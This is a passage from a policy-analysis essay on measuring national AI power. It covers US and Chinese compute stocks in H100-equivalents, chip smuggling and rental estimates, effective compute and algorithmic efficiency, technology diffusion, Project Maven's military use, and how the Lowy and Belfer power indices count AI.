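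A compute stock also avoids some faults of the older measures. Unlike CINC's energy component, a chip count weighted by speed does not rise with the power that inefficient chips waste. Chip designers also report their revenue every quarter, so the figures are months out of date rather than years.

### From sales to H100-equivalents

Most chip designers don't publish how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the number using methods that vary by company. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by price. AMD's AI chips brought in about $5 billion in 2024. If all of those chips had been MI300Xs, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, AMD would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 of them.

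Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, so the estimate starts from what its partner Broadcom earns on them. For Amazon, it starts from two large data centres that appear in satellite images. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, who sometimes disagree widely. You et al. estimate about 800,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The department may have counted only chips that China made without foreign parts.

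Chips differ too much in speed to add them up directly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into H100-equivalents, which express a chip's rated speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's rated speed / H100's rated speed)

A chip's rated speed here is the maximum number of 8-bit operations (calculations with low-precision numbers) it can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 is rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

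RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s. Converting both to H100-equivalents gives a fairly similar result. The conversion rates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, put the Huawei chips at about 230,000 H100-equivalents and the Nvidia chips at about 250,000.

Researchers then have to assign each chip to a country, either where its owner is headquartered or where the chip is located. Epoch AI has separate data sets for ownership and location. For location, it uses customs records, which work unusually well for AI chips because nearly all the advanced ones pass through packaging plants in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

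Finally, a compute stock should leave out chips that have burnt out or are no longer used. ChinaTalk doesn't deduct them, but for now this hardly matters, because if the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, everything that existed four years ago makes up less than 1 percent of it today. Retirement matters somewhat more for a country that has trouble buying new chips. The A100s and A800s that China bought legally between 2020 and 2023 still make up about 6 percent of the compute on its territory in ChinaTalk's count. Retirement would matter a great deal if annual sales stopped growing, because with a five-year chip life the true stock would level off after five years, while a running total of sales would keep rising.

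### An American lead of seven to one

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. That gives the United States a lead of about seven to one, whereas both CINC and GDP at purchasing power parity put China ahead. The lead is still growing, since the United States received 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, 何 reports, but they provide only about 10 percent of the compute because many are slower models.

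*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The first rate is higher partly because it covers 2023, when sales surged. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, a country that starts with 10 percent of the world's compute and adds none will see its share fall to about 3 percent.

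*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that some 60 giant data centres, three of them in China, hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of deployed AI compute. These figures imply that the world had roughly 44 million H100-equivalents by July 2026.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was about a quarter of the world's compute and nearly five times what all Chinese companies owned together.

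Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also rated about seven times as fast. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms have only begun to make in quantity. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

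### Location, ownership and use

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses a large cluster of AI chips in Johor, Malaysia, through the American cloud company Oracle. A count by location assigns this cluster to Malaysia, and a count by use assigns it to China. A count by ownership assigns it to the United States if Oracle owns the chips.

Such arrangements may be China's largest source of compute. ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies could use from all sources, at a time when Epoch AI estimated the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

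| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Running total as a share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 7% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 9% |
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 14% |

The running total explains why published figures for China differ so much. Epoch AI's count by ownership gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips and most of the smaller Chinese designers. Its count by location gives about 10 percent, and adding rented chips raises that to about 14 percent. A colleague of the article's author independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.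 Both estimates are rough, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only within a factor of ten.

Signal delay between China and the data centre does not seem to prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the article, which suggests that it would. The chips in a training run need very fast connections to one another, but an engineer can start the run and check on it from another continent. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

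Rented compute gives a state less security than compute at home, since another government can cut it off. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If the United States strictly enforced its rules on renting and smuggling and withdrew its export licences for Nvidia's H200, its lead in 2027 would be 12 to one instead of six to one. These measures would take little away from the American total, so roughly half of the compute that Chinese firms could use in 2027 depends on American leniency.

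A developer that trains a model on rented chips can copy it to a computer in its own country and keep running it after the rental ends. Cutting off access therefore limits how many copies a rival can run and what it can train next, but the rival keeps the models it has already trained.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Any count by location would include those chips in the American total.

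### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate combines two ways of measuring the same flow.

Indictments and press investigations describe chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s that were diverted or went missing from the legal supply chain. Most of these come from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, and the Singaporean company Megaspeed seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. The analysts adjusted the total for false allegations and for unreported smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling becomes public, and reached a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

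The chips also have to reach buyers in China, where selling them is legal. Journalists have interviewed dealers and seen contracts. One estimate multiplies the likely number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell, then adds deals that bypass the dealers. The median result is about 700,000 chips.

The close medians are encouraging, but both ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one median were badly wrong. The detection rate matters most. If the public learns of 10 percent of smuggling, the estimated total is eight times as high as if it learns of 80 percent.

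Customs records support the view that large amounts of AI chips are smuggled into China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found that China's statistics show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan's own do, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. Some of these servers are ordinary ones that can legally be sold to China, but those that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is as high as only AI servers sell for.

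Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so this would be at least a million H100-equivalents, and perhaps two million if most of the chips are newer and more efficient. That is well above Epoch AI's median, though the estimate from Nanos and colleagues also covers most of 2026.

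Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, smuggling wouldn't change which country is ahead. With a world total of 20 million and an American share of 72 percent, the United States leads by about 11 to one if China has only the chips it bought legally or made itself, and by about five to one if the smuggled chips are included. A government that assumes the first ratio when the second is correct still makes a serious mistake. Location verification, a set of methods for checking where a chip physically is, could help narrow the uncertainty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest in it among American policymakers.

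### How the United Arab Emirates came second

A widely available ranking gives very different results. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, published by the data-centre operator TRG Datacenters, puts the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million. China, with 400,000, is seventh, behind India.

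The ranking's totals for ten countries add up to about 79 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times the world total at the end of 2025, so these machines can't all have existed. The ranking also lists only 188,000 chips for the Emirates. To reach the country's listed total, each chip would have to be as fast as 123 H100s, but a B200 is only as fast as about two and a half.

The most likely explanation is that TRG Datacenters counted unbuilt data centres. It used Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, which include planned sites. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which could account for most of the 6.4 gigawatts the ranking lists for the country. A planned site often has an announced size but no order for chips, which would also explain why the chip count is so low.

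China comes out behind on both sides of this comparison. A note by the Federal Reserve (2026) that draws on the same source treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because they include only systems researchers could verify. It omits China from its chart of planned clusters for lack of information. The ranking lists 230 Chinese clusters, more than for any other country, but attributes to them less than a quarter of the compute that ChinaTalk finds inside China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper on Epoch AI's cluster data, puts the United States first in total performance with about 75 percent and China second with 15 percent.

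Any count of data centres that relies on public information will tend to understate China's, because democracies with listed companies and public planning rules reveal far more about their data centres than China does.

### What rated speed leaves out

A chip reaches its rated speed only if data arrive fast enough to keep it busy. When a chatbot answers a question, the chip first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and rereads the model from memory for each token.

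Suppose a model takes up 40 gigabytes, and a chip must read all of it to produce each token for a single user. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 100 tokens a second. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 84. The H20 is faster at this task, although its rated arithmetic speed is only about 15 percent of the H100's. If a chip serves many users at once, each pass through the model produces a token for each of them, and arithmetic speed matters more.

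Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted sales in April 2025. These chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by rated computing speed, but would count as about 1.8 million by memory speed, as much as all the compute inside China in ChinaTalk's count.

Huawei's chips also look better by this standard. The best version of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the rated speed of Nvidia's B300 but half the memory speed. Huawei also connects up to 384 chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72.

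Rated speed also leaves out factors that favour the United States. Software for Chinese chips is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so these chips spend more time idle or recovering from errors. Newer American systems are faster and also have better memory and networking. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the new chips went to the United States. Rated speed therefore probably understates both what China can do with its older chips and the advantage of the newest American ones, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

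The meaning of a compute total also depends on the numerical precision it assumes. One reader of the ChinaTalk article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. An H100 can do about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it assumes 16-bit numbers, or 0.8 million if it assumes 8-bit.

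### Effective compute

A better measure of what a country can do with its chips is effective compute:

E = S × u × a

S is the compute stock in H100-equivalents. Utilisation, u, is the useful work the stock does as a share of what it could do at its rated speed, so it falls when chips sit idle or wait for data. Algorithmic efficiency, a, is the capability developers get from each useful calculation, relative to a baseline. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the calculations, a rises from 1 to 3.

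Suppose country A has seven times as many H100-equivalents as country B, and both run their chips at 40 percent of rated speed. B's researchers then find a way to get three times as much from each calculation.

| | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same methods | 7 × 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 | 1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 7.0 |
| B becomes three times as efficient | 2.8 | 1 × 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 2.3 |
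| B also has worse software and uses only 30 percent | 2.8 | 1 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 3.1 |
| A copies B's methods | 7 × 0.4 × 3 = 8.4 | 0.9 | 9.3 |

A count of chips shows a lead of seven to one in every row. It misses both B's gain and the fact that B ends up further behind than it started once A has the same methods. In the last row, B's discovery still lets it do more than twice as much as before, but power over a rival depends on how the two sides' capabilities compare.

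The formula simplifies a good deal. A method that saves calculations in training may not save any when the finished model runs, so a country has several values of a. Developers also can't measure efficiency directly and must infer it from how well models do on tests.

### How quickly efficiency gains spread

A threefold gain is about what the whole field has achieved in a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, found a somewhat higher rate.

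If efficiency triples every year, the value of a new method depends on how long its inventor can keep it from the other side. A delay of L months gives the inventor an efficiency advantage of a factor of 3^(L/12). The table applies this factor to a country with a sevenfold lead in hardware and equal utilisation.

| Months until the other side catches up | Lead if the country with less compute innovates | Lead if the country with more compute innovates |
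|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 21 |

The country with less compute would have to stay about 21 months ahead in its methods to offset the whole hardware gap. Chinese developers have no such lead, since their best models trail the American ones by months.

A 2025 study gives some reason to think that a country with few chips can still find good methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett examined 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. He also found that the compute needed for the most demanding innovations doubled each year, so having few chips may become more of a limit.

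A country with more compute can benefit more from the same method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Removing important innovations one at a time from small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from methods that save proportionally more compute on larger models, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If new methods follow the same pattern, a country with seven times the compute will often gain more from a published method than the country that invented it. The size of this effect is uncertain because the results for large models were extrapolated from experiments on small ones.

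Methods spread fastest when developers publish their models, as Zhipu did in August 2026. Anyone who downloads such a model, including American firms with far more chips, benefits from its efficient design when running it. Developers can keep their training techniques secret for longer. DeepSeek has described many of its own in detail, while the leading American laboratories now publish little about theirs. For now this helps the United States, because American firms can apply published Chinese methods to their country's larger stock of compute, while American methods reach China more slowly.

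The compute stock seems a reasonable guide to relative strength when methods spread within a few months, and a poor one when either side can keep a large improvement in methods to itself for a year. Secrecy about unreleased models makes it hard to know which is the case.

### Private chips and state power

Most of the American compute stock belongs to companies that bought it to make money. According to Epoch AI, Google divides its chips between training its own models, improving products such as search and advertising, and renting capacity to others, and nobody outside the company knows the proportions. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the compute they use. The Chinese total in the same data set also refers to companies based in China, and doesn't mean that the Chinese government owns the chips.

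*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that companies' share of total performance has risen rapidly while the shares of governments and universities have fallen, which makes national totals a less direct measure of what governments have. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) compares where companies are headquartered with where production takes place across the whole industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. For Vietnam, the numbers are one and four. The presence of a headquarters or a factory in a country is not enough to establish government control.

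Private ownership alone is not a good reason to leave compute out. CINC counts steel regardless of who owns the steelworks, and private American firms made most of the steel that went into ships and tanks in the Second World War. Compute is even easier to redirect. Car factories needed months of refitting before they could build bombers, but a chip that ranks advertisements can switch to analysing satellite images the same day. American law already allows the government to put its orders ahead of a company's other orders when national defence requires it.

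Governments have so far found it easier to stop others from using private compute than to use it themselves. Nanos and colleagues write that after the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. The American government didn't need to own any chips to do this. Its power over a rival came from control over the supply of new chips, which the size of the American stock doesn't measure.

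The compute a government can use directly is the national stock multiplied by the share it can redirect. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, so Washington has more at its disposal unless Beijing can redirect more than seven times as large a share of its companies' chips. If Washington could redirect 10 percent of American compute, Beijing would need to redirect 72 percent of China's to match it. Beijing could conceivably do so in a crisis, since Chinese companies have less room to refuse, while American companies have shareholders, courts and foreign customers to consider. In a long war, the share Washington could redirect would probably rise well above 10 percent.

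A measure of national power should further discount compute located abroad. American companies own large data centres in the Persian Gulf, where they are subject to another government's laws and within range of Iran, which has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting broke out in 2026, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

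## How compute becomes usable power

Chips add to a state's power only after several further steps. Developers use them to train models and to run copies of those models. Firms, agencies and armed forces then have to use the copies to produce something that helps the state get its way, such as faster growth, better-aimed strikes or a rival's secrets. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but that ratio shrinks sharply in training, returns when the finished models run, and can shrink or grow again depending on who uses them and for what.

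### A gap of months

Analysts usually express the gap between two countries' models as the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

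Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. That comparison groups models by openness, not country. But Chinese firms publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the national gap may now be smaller than eight months.

Tests that rely on people's preferences show an even smaller gap. On the website Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for text in July 2026 and cost 40 percent less. The headline goes too far, since Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June, and voters ask many everyday questions that any strong model answers well. Still, Kimi K3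 outranked a model that had been Anthropic's best only weeks earlier.

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The meaning of that percentage depends on the scale. On a chess-style rating scale like Arena's, a 2.7 percent lead at around 1,500 points is about 40 points, so the stronger model would win 1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)), or about 56 percent, of direct comparisons.

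Measuring the gap in months has its own problem, because scores jump when developers release new models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, describes three ways to handle this. If one American model scores 140 in January, another scores 150 in June, and a Chinese model scores 146 in September, the gap is eight months measured from the weaker American model and three months measured from the stronger one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 146 in April, which makes the gap five months. scaling01 prefers fitting a line, which seems sensible, but one government may hear that the gap is three months and another that it is eight, based on the same data.

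On the evidence up to July, Chinese models probably lagged American ones by four to eight months on hard tasks and by almost nothing in ordinary conversation. America's sevenfold lead in compute would alone suggest a lag of about 21 months, given how quickly developers learn to get more from each calculation. The estimated lag is shorter partly because methods spread and because no American laboratory has the whole national stock of compute to itself. Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers (distillation), which gives them some of the benefit of a rival's compute.

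The lead in compute matters more again once the models are finished, because a country with seven times the chips can run about seven times as many copies of a similar model. If both countries' models can translate intercepted messages, the country with more copies can translate more of them. However, extra copies don't always make up for lower quality. A thousand copies of an older model may miss a network flaw that a newer one can find.

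### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Whether those copies make a country richer depends on who uses them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers have overtaken one another more by spreading new technologies through their economies than by inventing them or dominating the industries that make them.

Ding's argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use but which bring large gains only after those industries reorganise. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about 20 years to reach half. Factory owners had built their workshops around a central steam engine, with shafts and belts running to every machine. They gained little by swapping the engine for one big electric motor. They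 gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the floor to suit the work.

The historical evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools through American industry. In the 1980s, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding argues this was because American firms of all kinds made better use of computers. In both cases he stresses what he calls skill infrastructure, the colleges, technical standards and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

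Three cases can't settle the matter, since the United States also had a growing population and abundant raw materials, and Japan had a financial crash. But the argument points to a mistake analysts could plausibly make about AI, which is assuming that the country with the best laboratories will gain the most.

The argument does not clearly favour either China or the United States. Ding has found China much weaker at spreading technology than at producing it, and thinks the United States has the broader base of AI engineers. But Brookings analysts think Chinese AI firms are putting adoption first. Both could be right if China spread earlier technologies slowly and cheap open-weight models now make adoption easier.

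AI adoption in the United States is wide but shallow. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it every day. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey reports that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed saw any effect on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. These surveys cover different groups, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that many firms have adopted AI without reorganizing their work around it.

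Chinese figures are hard to compare with these. An official survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, but it counted individuals, including those who use it only for casual tasks. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but this target reflects the government's priorities more than actual use in factories and offices.

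AI is still limited at physical work in both countries. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, AI systems match or exceed people on many scientific and coding tests, while robots succeed in only 12 percent of real-world tasks. An economy where a large share of workers are in factories, warehouses and farms may therefore gain less from today's models than one with more office workers. This favours the United States for now, but improvements in robots could favour China, which has many more of them.

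### Why some armed forces adopt and others don't

Unlike companies, armed forces don't go bankrupt when they ignore a useful invention, though they may lose a war. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether they adopt a major innovation depends on how much it costs and how much they have to change their organisation to use it.

| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change |
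|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Fairly low |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High |

Britain built the first carriers with full-length flight decks, but its navy long treated them mainly as support for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies had overtaken it by the Second World War. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet established groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while newer groups with fewer fixed habits did. Horowitz expects money to limit who gets an expensive weapon. But when an innovation is cheap and disruptive, the richest armed forces may lose their advantage, because they have the most old equipment, careers and routines to protect.

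Military AI can require both heavy spending and organisational change. Training a leading model costs billions, but a defence ministry can rent one for a small part of its budget or download a slightly weaker one for free. So for most armed forces, changing the organisation is probably harder than finding the money.

Project Maven shows how long it can take to turn compute into usable power. The Pentagon started it in 2017 so that software could pick out objects in drone footage. It grew into a targeting system, now run by the software company Palantir, that shows satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked with it through years of exercises, with software engineers sitting beside soldiers and changing the program as they went. By the end, a targeting cell of about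 20 people could do work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An index that counts troops would record such a reduction as a loss.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

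The cause is still in dispute. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

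Whatever the investigation finds, faster targeting shifts the burden to the people who check the targets. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day, which any army can spare. But the checks help only if those people have recent images and the authority to stop a strike, and if commanders are willing to wait. If software finds targets faster than anyone can check them, an AI lead may produce more strikes without achieving more of the government's war aims.

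### Uses that need little adoption

Ding and Horowitz both describe technologies that many people have to learn to use. Some of the most important uses of AI may not require that.

AI research can benefit from AI without wide adoption. If a model speeds up the development of its successor, only the laboratory that built it has to adopt it, and most of that laboratory's few thousand employees already work with it every day. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This change came while three-quarters of American businesses used no AI. A lead could grow this way for years before it visibly affected farms, hospitals or infantry battalions.

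A few dozen people with a model that finds software flaws can break into a foreign network without retraining an army or redesigning a factory. In Horowitz's terms, such cyber operations resemble nuclear weapons, which demand a great deal of money but comparatively little reorganisation. Defence is much harder, because thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities must install the repair for each flaw, and a single one that doesn't may be enough for the attacker. A country with the best models but slow, careless adoption at home could therefore be very dangerous to others while being easy to attack itself.

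This argument is correct about the first step but omits the later ones. Stolen messages help a government only if it reads them in time and acts on them. Breaking into a power grid does not make the rival give way over a border or a trade dispute. Faster AI research produces better models, but these still have to reach firms and soldiers before they change much, except in the few uses that a small team can run by itself.

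Better models may also be easier to adopt. Factory owners had to rearrange their machines around the electric motor, but an AI agent that can read the manuals, learn the software and ask colleagues questions could fit into an office much as a new employee does. If so, the 20 years that factories needed is a poor guide to how long firms will take with AI. The low daily use in Gallup's survey suggests that most workplaces don't use AI this way yet.

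Whether having the best model or adopting AI widely matters more depends on the kind of contest. In a crisis lasting a few weeks, a small team with the best model may matter more than widespread use of AI at work. Over 10 or 20 years, adoption probably decides which country has the larger economy and can therefore spend more on everything else. Several indices now include AI in some form, but a single score can hardly reflect both advantages.

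### The Lowy Asia Power Index

The *Asia Power Index* (2026), published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores 27 countries and territories on 131 indicators. It compares each country with the best and worst performers on each indicator, then takes a weighted average of eight measures. The weights below come from the institute's *What is Power?*, and the last column lists indicators through which a lead in AI might change the score.

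| Measure | Weight | Where AI might register |
|---|---|---|
| Economic capability | 17.5% | GDP, productivity, supercomputers |
| Military capability | 17.5% | Cyber capabilities, intelligence networks |
| Economic relationships | 15% | Trade and foreign investment |
| Future resources | 10% | GDP forecasts for 2035 |
| Diplomatic influence | 10% | Experts' opinions of a government |
| Cultural influence | 10% | Exports of cultural services |
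| Resilience | 10% | Government effectiveness |
| Defence networks | 10% | Arms sales |

The Lowy Institute's index includes compute only in the form of supercomputers. The Lowy Institute (2018) listed the indicator as the number of a country's machines on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its *Economic capability* (2026) still names that ranking as a source. The TOP500 covers only machines that their owners submit, and it tests them on high-precision scientific arithmetic. Most companies don't enter their AI data centres, and China has largely stopped submitting its best machines.

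Even a perfect count of supercomputers would barely change a country's overall score. Technology is one of four parts of economic capability, and the 2018 list includes at least seven technology indicators. If each level divides its weight equally, a country that rose from worst to best on supercomputers would gain about 0.6 points out of 100.

Diplomacy can move the score by that much in a year. *United States stumbles* (Marston and Sato, 2026) reports that American diplomatic influence fell by six points to 76.7 after the Iran war and a series of tariffs. Diplomatic influence has a weight of 10 percent, so the fall took 0.6 points off the American total.

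The overall scores for 2026 are 78.9 for the United States and 73.6 for China, the smallest gap since the index began in 2018. Lowy Institute's *China* (2026) shows that China's score slipped by 0.1, so the gap narrowed because the American score fell further. Shen (2026), in *China narrows US lead in Asia power index*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that the war cut the American lead in military capability by using up weapons stocks and drawing forces to the Middle East. The war in which Maven sped up American strikes therefore lowered the American score. This seems reasonable for a measure of power in Asia, because software can find 1,000 targets in a day but a factory needs much longer to replace the missiles.

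According to Shen, the institute's report also says that Chinese AI models now rival American ones in quality. On economic capability, the part of the index that includes technology, the two countries score almost the same, 86.7 and 86.1. That score includes almost no measures of AI, but a reader could easily conclude from the near-tie that neither country has an advantage in AI.

For the top two countries in the Lowy Institute's rankings, the weights matter at least as much as the data. The institute says it found through sensitivity analysis that the data mattered more, which may hold for the 27 countries as a group. China scores 91.8 on economic relationships and the United States scores 58, a gap of 33.8 points. Because the United States is 5.3 points ahead overall, its average lead on the other seven measures must be about 12.2 points. The two countries would tie if economic relationships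 had a weight of about 27 percent instead of 15, with the other weights scaled down proportionally. Someone who thinks trade and investment matter most in Asia could defend that weight.

### Harvard's index of critical technologies

The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives AI much more weight. It scores 25 countries in five sectors. Semiconductors count for 35 percent of the total, AI for 25, biotechnology for 20, space for 15 and quantum technologies for 5. To set these weights, the researchers rated each sector from one to five on six criteria, such as geopolitical significance and supply chain risk. They call the weights provisional and let users change them with sliders.

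The accompanying report by Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025) lists what makes up the AI score.

| Part of the AI score | Weight within AI | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Number of notable models |
| Computing power | 15% | Number of ranked supercomputers |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband connections |
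| Accuracy of top models | 10% | Win rates on benchmarks |
| International role | 2.5% | Summits, agreements and initiatives |
| Regulation | 2.5% | Number of AI-related laws |

Computing power accounts for 15 percent of a sector that makes up 25 percent of the index, or 3.75 percent of the total. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the TOP500 supercomputer ranking misses the compute that matters for AI, and say they used it because better estimates mostly cover only the United States and China. They found that China's computing power was similar to Europe's, in large part because of what the ranking leaves out.

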